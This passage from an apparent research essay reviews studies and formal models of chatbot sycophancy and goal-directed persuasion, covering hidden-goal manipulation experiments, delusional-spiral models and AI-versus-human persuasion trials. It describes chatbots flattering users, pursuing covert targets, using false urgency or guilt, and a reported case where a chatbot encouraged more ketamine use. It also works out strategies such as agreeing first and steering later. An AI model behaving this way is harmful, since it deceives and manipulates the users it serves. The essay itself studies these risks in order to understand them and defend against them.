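| Tone | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
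| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also praised them, but more authentic if it kept a neutral tone. People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. Twenty-six people who had talked to the flattering, agreeing chatbot wrote sceptical comments about it, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him thought it did so because he was making good points.

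Sun and Wang suggest that friendly signals can add up until people suspect a strategy. Their evidence is fairly weak. The effect on authenticity only just reached statistical significance, and participants rated the praising chatbots as barely more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). Opinions about self-driving cars did not shift significantly overall. Of the participants who used the neutral chatbot that agreed with them, 73% held or strengthened their original view, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral, balanced one, but the average change was no larger.

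Other experiments suggest the opposite. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study consistently rated sycophantic replies as more trustworthy. They were judging advice about quarrels they had a stake in, and the alternative reply took the other person's side. Sun and Wang's participants were discussing cars, and the alternative was a balanced discussion. The results may differ because people welcome support when they feel accused but find it tiresome when they only want to talk.

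Finding a chatbot insincere is also different from thinking that it wants something. A yes man's praise is worthless as evidence, but it gives people no reason to fear that he is steering them toward a goal. The 26 sceptics thought the flattering chatbot overly agreeable and possibly insincere or manipulative, but in the comments Sun and Wang quote, nobody names anything in particular it might have wanted. That kind of distrust may make a chatbot less persuasive in general without alerting the user to a particular goal.

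### How users catch a flatterer

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) looked at what people do outside the laboratory. Its data are 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025, collected by searching a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words connected with sycophancy.

The praise itself was the most obvious clue, especially when ChatGPT opened by calling an ordinary question brilliant. Some users tested ChatGPT deliberately. One who relied on it for a start-up proposed intentionally bad business ideas and found that it supported those too. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or asked ChatGPT again with a different slant and got the opposite answer. One user recommended checking at least three independent sources.

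These are the checks on source and content that Sperber and his colleagues described, adapted to a machine. A chatbot is in some ways easier to test than a person. A user can ask ChatGPT the same question ten times while pretending to be someone else each time, which a customer can't do with a salesman.

Many users also believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people talking and sell subscriptions, much as social media companies do. This is a form of persuasion knowledge, although the users were suspicious of the company. Knowing that a company wants their time and money might not help users notice that someone wants an invoice approved.

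Users who noticed the flattery responded in very different ways. Some wrote standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or phrased their questions to hide which answer they hoped for. Some moved to another chatbot, and a few stopped using AI for anything personal. One described giving up a project altogether after realising that their confidence in it had come from praise they had believed at the time but now discounted.

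Others learned to skip the compliments and read the rest. This avoids the part of sycophancy that people enjoy, but if Rathje and colleagues are right, the selection of facts is what changes minds, and people who skip the compliments still read those facts.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% were negative. Some people who were isolated or recovering from trauma said the validation had helped them, and a user who worked in mental health defended it. These users had noticed the same behaviour as the critics but did not want protection from it.

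The study can't show how often people detect sycophancy, because its estimates come from counting words and the researchers searched for posts about sycophancy. Their search missed users who never noticed it, who would interest a manipulator most.

### A goal that nobody notices

Resistance depends on what people think a speaker wants, so a system that hid its goal might meet very little resistance. The shopper discounts the assistant's compliment only if she thinks of the commission. In the forewarning experiments, the unwarned groups heard the same speakers with the same intentions and were more easily persuaded. People also aren't good at spotting deceit without help. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined over 200 experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

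So the case for expecting resistance is strongest when a persuader is open about its aim and weakest when the aim is hidden. Even a hidden persuader risks exposure once it starts to push for that aim, as when Priya's chatbot names a supplier. If she becomes suspicious and looks back over the month, she may discount everything the chatbot told her, as the user with the abandoned project did.

Scale also makes manipulation harder to hide. A con man's victims seldom meet and hear slightly different stories, whereas users of the same chatbot post their conversations online, where thousands of strangers can compare them. If the chatbot recommended the same unknown supplier to several finance departments, somebody would probably notice. A system could vary its story or limit itself to a few victims, but it would lose some of the advantage of reaching millions of people.

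### Two kinds of disclosure

Governments could try to make concealment harder by requiring companies to make disclosures. The content of those disclosures matters, because telling people that a machine wrote a message does not tell them what the message is for.

Labels of the first kind seem to do little to reduce persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested them in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages changed people's views by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Similarly, in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label lowered people's trust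 in advice about a quarrel but not its influence on them.

These results make sense if people resist persuasion when they see a motive behind it. Readers who see the label "An AI wrote this" don't learn what anyone hopes to gain, and many people think of machines as neutral. The label is even less useful in a conversation with ChatGPT, since users already know what they are talking to.

The second kind of disclosure would tell Tom that a divorce law firm runs his chatbot and hopes he will become a client. The closest evidence comes from the five experiments in which warning people of persuasive intent, without mentioning the topic, reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations. Those experiments were done before 2000 and did not involve chatbots. They also used a single message, whereas Tom might talk to his chatbot for weeks and gradually forget who runs it.

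Researchers could test both kinds of disclosure at once by giving three groups the same persuasive chatbot. One group would get no notice, another would learn only that they were talking to an AI, and the third would learn what the AI was instructed to make them believe. With about 110 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average one in Wood and Quinn's review. The test would be worth repeating with a request for money or a signature, because people may tolerate a declared aim more readily when the chatbot is only trying to change their opinion.

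If warning people of an intent to persuade reduces a chatbot's influence, as it did for human speakers, an honest operator who announces his goal could influence some users less than a sycophantic chatbot does by accident. The lower bound would then not hold for his system. A fraudster would not disclose his goal, so his victims would have no warning unless it came from somewhere else, such as a bank that asks customers before a large transfer whether someone has told them to make it.

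## Suspicion in formal models of communication

Experiments show that people discount what they hear from a speaker with an aim, but not whether they discount it enough. To judge that, we need to know what a perfectly rational listener would believe. Economists and cognitive scientists have worked this out for several simple situations. Real people are less rational, but if a kind of suspicion fails to protect even an ideal reasoner, it probably won't protect Tom much either.

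### A source that might have an aim

Suppose Ruth thinks that some claim, X, is 50% likely to be true, and asks a source about it. An honest source looks into the matter and gets it right 80% of the time, so it says "X" with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false. A source with a fixed aim always says "X". Ruth hears "X" without knowing which kind of source she has. If t is the probability that it is honest,

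belief in X = (0.8t + (1 − t)) / (t + 2(1 − t))

The numerator is the chance of hearing "X" if X is true, and the denominator adds the chance of hearing it if X is false. If Ruth is sure that the source is honest, her belief rises to 80%. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the source has the fixed aim, her belief rises to about 77%, and at a 50% chance it rises only to 60%. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) uses the same formula for an adviser who may be biased.

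A little suspicion hardly matters for a single statement, but it matters a lot if the source repeats itself. Suppose an honest source checks again each time Ruth asks, and she always hears "X".

| Times Ruth hears "X" | Sure of honesty | 5% chance of a fixed aim | 50% chance of a fixed aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% | 53% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 55% | 50% |

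If a listener starts with a 5% suspicion that the source is pushing X, her belief in X climbs to 90% and then falls as reports in favor of X accumulate. An honest source that is wrong a fifth of the time would probably have reported against X at least once in ten tries, so ten reports in favor start to look like evidence that the source is pushing X.

A sycophant, unlike the source with a fixed aim, confirms whatever view Ruth has just expressed. If she says that she leans towards X, the sycophant says "X" whether or not it is true. The source with a fixed aim would do the same, so the first row of the table doesn't change. Agreement alone therefore doesn't make a source more persuasive to a rational listener. A sycophantic chatbot moves Ruth to 80% only if she thinks it is honest, and a goal-directed system that she thought was honest would move her just as far. Sycophancy works better in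 practice because users are less likely to suspect it.

The two suspicions have different consequences when the source contradicts Ruth. Suppose she is still undecided and tries out the view that X is false, and the source says "X". A sycophant would never contradict her, so if she suspects only sycophancy, she concludes that the source is honest and raises her confidence in X to the full 80%, even if she had thought the source 50% likely to be a sycophant. But a system with the fixed aim of promoting X would also have said "X", and she would trust it as much as an honest source.

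### When both sides know that their interests differ

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker when both know that their interests differ. In this kind of communication, which economists call cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't verify it.

Suppose Tom has found out that a law firm runs his chatbot. He needs between 0 and 20 hours of a solicitor's time, with every figure equally likely, and the chatbot has the exact figure. Tom wants to buy only the hours he needs, while the firm wants to sell him two more. If Tom believed exact figures from the chatbot, it would add two hours to each. Tom would expect this and subtract two, so the chatbot would add four, and soon Tom could learn nothing from the exact figures.

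Tom can still trust a vaguer answer. Suppose the chatbot says "a little" when he needs less than 6 hours and "a lot" when he needs more. Tom then buys 3 hours or 13, the middle of each range. If he needs 5, the firm would like to sell him 7, which is closer to 3 than to 13, so the firm gains nothing by exaggerating.

Crawford and Sobel proved that talk of this kind always follows such a pattern, with the speaker revealing only the range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn. If the firm wanted to sell Tom five extra hours instead of two, no division into ranges would work, and he should ignore the chatbot.

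A fraudster wants his fake invoice paid regardless of the truth about the supplier. If Priya knew this, she would learn nothing from his chatbot's recommendation, even if it had long agreed with her about gravity. In this model, mirroring the victim first helps a manipulator only if it convinces the victim that they want the same thing.

People in laboratory experiments behave somewhat like this. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, experts pandered to what the decision maker already favoured, and decision makers partly discounted the advice. Disclosing the experts' incentives could improve communication, but it didn't guarantee unbiased advice. Most participants were also somewhat reluctant to lie, which we can't assume of a chatbot.

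### Choosing which evidence to produce

A speaker whose aim is known can still gain a good deal if he controls what evidence is produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who knows this. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full result.

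The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts in 60% of cases, although she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. Her beliefs are right on average, but the prosecutor has arranged the evidence so that as many cases as possible just reach her threshold. She reaches no more correct verdicts than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

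A chatbot could do something similar by advising Priya on how to check a supplier. If it suggests looking for a professional website and a company number, every genuine supplier will pass, but so will many fake ones. Even if Priya realises the test is weak, a pass may be just enough to persuade her. A manipulator who has mirrored her for a month is well placed to suggest the test, because she already asks him what to do next.

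The result assumes that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal what the investigation finds. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In its model, a report is genuine with some probability. Otherwise the sender chooses its message, and the listener can't tell which has happened. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor can sometimes replace the real result with "guilty". If he can do so in at most 3 cases out of 7, he can compensate with a stricter test and still get 60 convictions. Beyond that, no test can raise the chance of guilt after a "guilty" report to 50%, and convictions drop to zero. So distrust may have no effect on what a manipulator achieves until it passes a threshold, above which it may stop him altogether.

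### A friend until the stakes are high enough

Unlike the judge, who knows what the prosecutor wants, a con man's victim doesn't know the con man's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who has to decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hidden opponent can do this too, behaving like a friend until a decision comes along where betrayal gains him more than his reputation is worth.

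Suppose a fraudster secretly controls Priya's chatbot, which will advise her on nine purchases of £50 and then on one of £20,000. Cheating her early would gain the fraudster £50 but risk the £20,000, so the chatbot gives good advice on the first nine purchases and cheats her on the tenth.

The nine good recommendations should reassure her only if some hidden opponents would have cheated by now. If every opponent waits for the big purchase, friends and opponents have behaved identically so far, and an initial suspicion of 5% should stay at 5%. If half of the opponents would have cheated by now, her suspicion should drop to about 2.6%.

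With 5% suspicion, the expected loss on the £20,000 invoice is £1,000, so a reliable check on the supplier is worth paying up to £1,000 for. The expected loss on a £50 purchase is £2.50, which hardly justifies a phone call. Suspicion therefore protects a rational listener best when the stakes are high and checking is easy, and much less against a long series of small losses.

Morris describes a later version of this model, by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in which even a well-informed adviser is sometimes wrong. A bad adviser can then alternate between telling the truth to build his reputation and lying to profit from it. One bad recommendation doesn't expose him, since it could be an honest mistake. Chatbots make many honest mistakes, so a manipulative chatbot's lies could pass for errors too.

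Agreeing first and steering later is an easier version of Sobel's strategy. His opponent has to give accurate and valuable information, whereas a mirroring chatbot only has to agree. Agreement can substitute for accuracy as long as the user can't check the truth. In Morris's model, the listener learns after each decision whether the advice was right. If Tom's chatbot agrees that his partner has emptied their savings account, he can likewise check the balance. But Priya may never get a clear answer about gravity, so her chatbot's agreement can keep counting in its favour.

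Suspicion can also discourage honest advice, which is Morris's main subject. An honest financial adviser may keep quiet about a good share because a crook trying to offload surplus stock would recommend it too. He cares about his reputation only because he wants his client to listen to him next time. If the future matters enough to him, he conveys no useful information at all. Similarly, developers who are very anxious to keep a chatbot from seeming sycophantic might make it hesitant to tell users when they are right.

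### How a rational user could spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of a delusional spiral, using a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. She doesn't know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and begins at 50%. In the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

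1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot tells her about one headline.
4. She updates her belief.

An impartial chatbot picks a headline at random and reports it accurately, while a sycophantic one makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They cite an estimate that 50 to 70% of leading chatbots' replies are sycophantic. They counted a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

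In the first version of the model, the user is naive and takes the chatbot to be impartial. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so her belief in danger rises from 50% to 99% after she hears 12 more reports of danger than of safety. With an impartial chatbot, this happens only by bad luck, in a little under 0.8% of conversations on these settings. The rate is significantly higher even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic, and it reaches 50% when all of them are. The user then learns nothing about the world and becomes certain of one view or the other, depending on what she happened to say early on.

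The model's settings imply a tipping point. If half the replies are sycophantic and the user is more than 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the next reply is more likely than not to make her surer. Below 60%, the accurate replies tend to bring her confidence back down. If 80% of replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is only 52.5%, so a few unlucky rounds can push her past it.

To separate sycophancy from unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused some spirals, but at every level it caused fewer than the sycophantic chatbot, because random claims don't become more one-sided as the user becomes more confident.

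### Why true statements can be harder to resist

Chandra and colleagues tried two seemingly obvious remedies, first separately and then together. One was to stop chatbots from inventing things, and the other was to warn users about sycophancy.

In the first test, the sycophant could report only real headlines, though it still chose the one that suited the user. Spirals became rarer but didn't disappear. Under the model's settings, when half the replies are sycophantic, this restriction raises the tipping point from 60% to about 92%, which very few users reach by chance. When every reply is sycophantic, the restricted tipping point is only about 71%.

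In the second test, the user knew how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how often this one would behave that way. She estimated this along with the truth about vaccines as she went. Spirals became much rarer, at roughly 1.5% or less at every level of sycophancy. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic. They declined from 60% upwards because the user soon noticed the constant agreement and stopped learning from the chatbot, so her belief stayed near 50%.

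When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful sycophant misled informed users more often than the inventing one did. They suggest that selection is harder to detect than invention. Under the model's settings, an impartial chatbot supports the view an undecided user has just voiced 50% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters and is free to invent supports it every time, so a single contradiction would rule it out. One that always flatters but sticks to real headlines supports it only 74% of the time, because on some days neither headline fits her view. She would need a much longer conversation to tell this apart from honest agreement. She also has a reason to keep listening, because the headlines are true and still somewhat informative.

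Chandra and colleagues compare their result to the prosecutor's, since in both cases the listener knows the strategy and it still works. A trained chatbot fits that comparison better than most human advisers do, because training fixes how it selects facts before the conversation starts, while a human adviser can change approach partway through.

The informed user is strongly protected against false certainty. A rational listener is right as often as she expects to be, provided that her assumptions about the source allow for what it is really doing. When she is 99% sure, she is wrong about one time in a hundred. If she starts at 50%, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the kinds of source she thought possible. The naive user lacks this protection because her assumptions are wrong. Chandra and colleagues rightly say that awareness isn't a complete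 cure and that small increases in risk matter when a billion people use chatbots, but in their model awareness removes most of the danger.

Awareness of sycophancy may protect real users less than it protects the informed user in the model. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On his chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. According to Chandra and colleagues, both he and Allan Brooks eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, and both kept spiralling. A user who becomes suspicious late has to undo months of confirmation, while the model's user is suspicious from the first message.

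Some people could resist better than the model's ideal reasoner, which the researchers describe as an upper limit. A man who ignored everything a chatbot told him would never spiral, and real users can also ask a friend or read a newspaper, which the user in the model can't do. The 50% starting point also matters. Someone who gave a strange idea a one-in-a-million chance would almost never voice it, so a sycophantic chatbot would almost never confirm it, and she would need to hear 46 more reports for it than against it to become 99% sure. The model is therefore better at explaining how someone undecided becomes certain than how anyone comes to think that they live in a false universe.

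### When the chatbot changes too

The sycophant in this model follows the same rule throughout, whereas the chatbot in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) shifts with the user. A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. On this account, the chatbot adapts to the fears a user brings into the conversation, and its replies then seem to be independent confirmation of them.

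To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play users with varying levels of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. Each simulated user began by saying that coworkers had gone to lunch without them, perhaps on purpose. The chatbot had one of six personalities, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia in the user's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next reply (coefficient 0.450), and paranoia in the chatbot's replies predicted paranoia in the user's next message (0.374).

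If we read those coefficients as points on the scale, an extra point of paranoia from the user adds 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, which in turn adds only about 0.17 points to the user's next message. This loop alone would soon die out. A lasting spiral also requires each side's earlier paranoia to carry over into its later messages, as it does with people and with a chatbot that rereads the whole conversation before each reply.

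This evidence is weaker than chat logs of real deluded users, which show a similar pattern, because the same language model played both speakers and the judge, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking and call much of their proposal speculative. Their model is useful mainly as a reminder that a chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation, so a user who tested it on the first day might be wrong about it a month later.

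### Giving the simulated chatbot a target

Chandra and colleagues point out that their sycophant isn't trying to convince the user of anything. If she becomes certain that vaccines are dangerous, that is simply where the conversation went. But we can use the same settings to work out what would happen if the chatbot had a target. Suppose its biased replies always support the claim that vaccines are dangerous, whatever the user has said. For a naive user, the approximate chances of a catastrophic spiral within 100 rounds are as follows. (The figures follow from the model's settings and are not among the published results.)

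| The chatbot's biased replies | Support the user's view | Support the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all replies, with inventions | 30% | over 99% |
| All replies, with real headlines only | 15% | over 95% |

The sycophant is less effective because it also strengthens true beliefs whenever the user voices them. The system with a target far exceeds accidental influence when the listener suspects nothing, and it can control the direction of that influence without saying anything false. This is the strongest support for the lower-bound argument from the formal models, but it depends on the user never questioning why the chatbot repeatedly warns her about vaccines.

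A user who knows about sycophancy might not do much better. Suppose the chatbot agrees with her for a month, so she learns to discount its agreement, and then starts to steer her toward a target belief. When it contradicts her, she reasons that a sycophantic reply would have agreed, so this one must be impartial, and she gives it full weight. If she is 50% sure of the target belief when the steering begins, 12 such replies make her 99% sure. Real people may be harder to steer this way, since participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw disagreeing chatbots as biased. If so, a manipulator would have reason to prefer small steps that feel like agreement.

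The user regains the 1% protection only if she allows for the possibility that the chatbot has this particular target. Even then, the 1% is an average over everything she considers possible, so if she gives the target only a 5% chance, a chatbot that has it could still make her 99% sure of a falsehood in up to about 20% of conversations. If she never considers the target, there is no limit on how often this could happen.

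## What happens when a system is given a goal

In the formal models, a chatbot with a target can move an unsuspecting listener much further than one that only agrees with her. The cleanest test on real people would compare conversations in which a chatbot has a target with conversations in which the same chatbot has none. Few studies have done this, and in most of them people talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes.

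### The same chatbot with and without a position

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. The researchers asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For one group, the researchers gave the chatbot no position. For a second group, they told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and for a third, that feminism had gone too far, in both cases as long as the position was tenable. They never told it to persuade anyone. A fourth group only recorded their own views.

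Compared with this last group, people whose chatbot held that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. Those whose chatbot held the opposite view moved 0.38 points towards "too far". The chatbot with no position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", probably because GPT-4o leans that way.

For the lower-bound argument, it is better to compare the two directed chatbots with the chatbot that had no position. On that comparison, the instruction made a difference of about 0.59 points in one direction and 0.75 in the other. The gap between those figures could easily be chance, so they don't clearly show the lopsidedness that Frantzi and colleagues emphasise. A single sentence of instruction gave some control over direction, even against the model's own leaning, but the changes were small, at no more than a tenth of the scale.

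The chatbots usually remained agreeable even when directed to pursue a position. The researchers had a Gemini model judge whether each conversation was sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot reinforced the person's opinion or softened its objections until they posed no real challenge. The model labelled 87% of conversations sycophantic when the chatbot had been given a position, and 98% when it hadn't.

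Sycophancy had no detectable relation to how far opinions moved, and it didn't seem to push people further towards the side they had started on. This evidence is limited because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random. With so few non-sycophantic conversations, the estimate is uncertain by about half a point either way, which is more than the whole effect of the chatbot with no position.

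Participants seem to have misjudged how much the conversation influenced them. They rated all three chatbots as about equally persuasive, although the measured effects differed. They gave higher ratings for persuasiveness, agreement and enjoyment when the chatbot was sycophantic, and sycophancy raised the agreement ratings most when the chatbot had taken a position. Praise may therefore have hidden some of the disagreement. The follow-up questions didn't cover motives, so we can't tell how many participants suspected that the chatbot had instructions.

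The chatbot argued much better for one side than for the other. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more, and it addressed the stated reasons of only 25% of the people who disagreed, compared with 83% when it argued the other side. Its training may have made it less inclined to argue for that side, or, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge, there may be fewer good arguments for it. Either way, how persuasive a system with a goal can be is limited by how well it can argue for that goal.

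### A hidden goal and a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o pursue a hidden goal, whereas the chatbot in the voice study argued openly for its position. The 233 participants imagined facing three everyday decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Someone choosing a fitness tracker, for example, could pick a suitable model, an overpriced one, a cheap one with a costly subscription, or one that probably didn't exist.

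Participants rated the options, discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second had a secret target, one of the harmful options. It would earn 100 points for getting the user to favour that option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same target and scoring, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

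| Version of the chatbot | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures.) The hidden goal added about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision, while the tactics added nothing measurable. With only about 39 people in each group, the study could have missed a ten-point difference in either direction.

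Sabour and colleagues also told the version with a hidden goal but no list of tactics to reason about each user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and they gave every version the user's personality scores. The hidden-goal version may therefore have inferred much of what was on the list.

The figures include people who moved to a harmful option other than the target, so a harmful shift counts as a success for the manipulator only if any harmful option will do. Ratings of the target also rose more with the manipulative versions than with the neutral one, by roughly a third to two-thirds of a standard deviation. So the chatbots had some control over which option people moved toward, but less than one might infer from the 30 points.

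The tactics did make people more suspicious about purchases. Nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned signs of one in their comments. In the purchase decisions, 29% did so after talking to the version with a hidden goal and tactics, compared with 13% for the version with only a hidden goal and none for the neutral version. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 10%, 8% and 2.5%, and neither manipulative version was clearly above the neutral one. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, since most adults have met far more pushy salespeople than manipulative advisers on friendship. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who had talked to a manipulative version called it helpful.

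The neutral chatbot in this experiment gave good advice. Participants who used it moved towards the best purchase in 32% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative versions. The 30-point gap therefore reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice, and it might have been smaller with a flattering chatbot as the comparison. The decisions were hypothetical, and few people have strong preferences about an unnamed fitness tracker, so the chatbots rarely had to overcome a firm view. The researchers also excluded anyone with a mental illness, whereas many of the people in the reported crises already had one.

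### Telling a model to manipulate

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative techniques on a much larger sample. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal both when they told it to manipulate and when they didn't. In the conversations about public policy, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of replies with at least one manipulative technique, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt, from 8.8% to 30.3%.

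The effect on participants was much smaller. The study covered public policy, investment and health supplements, with four outcomes for each. The two belief outcomes were whether people who already leaned towards the goal came to favour it more strongly and whether people who leaned against it changed sides. The other two measured actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Akbulut and colleagues report that the instruction to manipulate clearly increased only two of the twelve outcomes. It strengthened existing views about investments and got more people to change sides about supplements. It made no significant difference to any outcome in the policy conversations, where they had counted the techniques.

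Some techniques may have been counterproductive. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act as it urged, while disparaging others and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more belief change. Reactance, the tendency to resist pressure, could explain why fear and guilt failed. But the chatbot may also have used those appeals because the person was already resisting.

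The study had no chatbot without a goal, and the control group's cards were slanted towards one option. The results therefore show the effect of adding an instruction to manipulate to a chatbot that already has a goal, but not the effect of giving it the goal. On policy and investments, both versions of the chatbot got more people to change sides than the slanted cards did. A covert goal was enough to move some people against their initial view, even without an instruction to manipulate.

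These results and those of Sabour and colleagues suggest that instructions to manipulate add little once a system has a goal. They don't show that manipulation is useless, because the models may manipulate without being told to, as Gemini did in almost one in eleven of its policy replies. Better tactics might also work where these crude ones failed.

### Arguing people out of their views

Ordinary argument may do more than any of these tactics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The successful methods led the models to give more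 information but also made them less accurate.

This is one of the few direct measurements of headroom. An increase of 51% would turn a 10-point change of opinion into a 15-point one, which could swing a close election but is far from controlling what people think. The small role of tailoring also weakens the idea that personal data would give a goal-directed system a large advantage. Still, a system that has talked with someone for a month could know things that a profile leaves out, such as whom she trusts at work.

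*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

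| Persuader | Average change compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| AI | about 14 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |

Many of these participants initially opposed the policy that the persuader was promoting. Among them, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. This is the best evidence so far that a system with a goal can persuade people to accept a position they had rejected. The AI was very persuasive even though the persuader's position must have been obvious to most participants, which research on forewarning suggests made them more resistant.

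The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

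This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Slowing the AI down also made people enjoy talking to it less and feel less understood, though those ratings fell only about half as much as ratings of argument strength. It's also unclear why more claims help. People may add up the arguments, come across the one that matters to them, or just take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

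Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether the participant felt that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). This is evidence against the theory of epistemic vigilance, which relies on people checking what they hear against what they know. Most participants probably knew too little about the policies to check much.

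The fourth experiment measured an action. After a median of ten minutes with either an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. But it is easy to agree to give away a small windfall to help children. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing people's attitudes did not necessarily change their behaviour, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

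In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

### Information and validation

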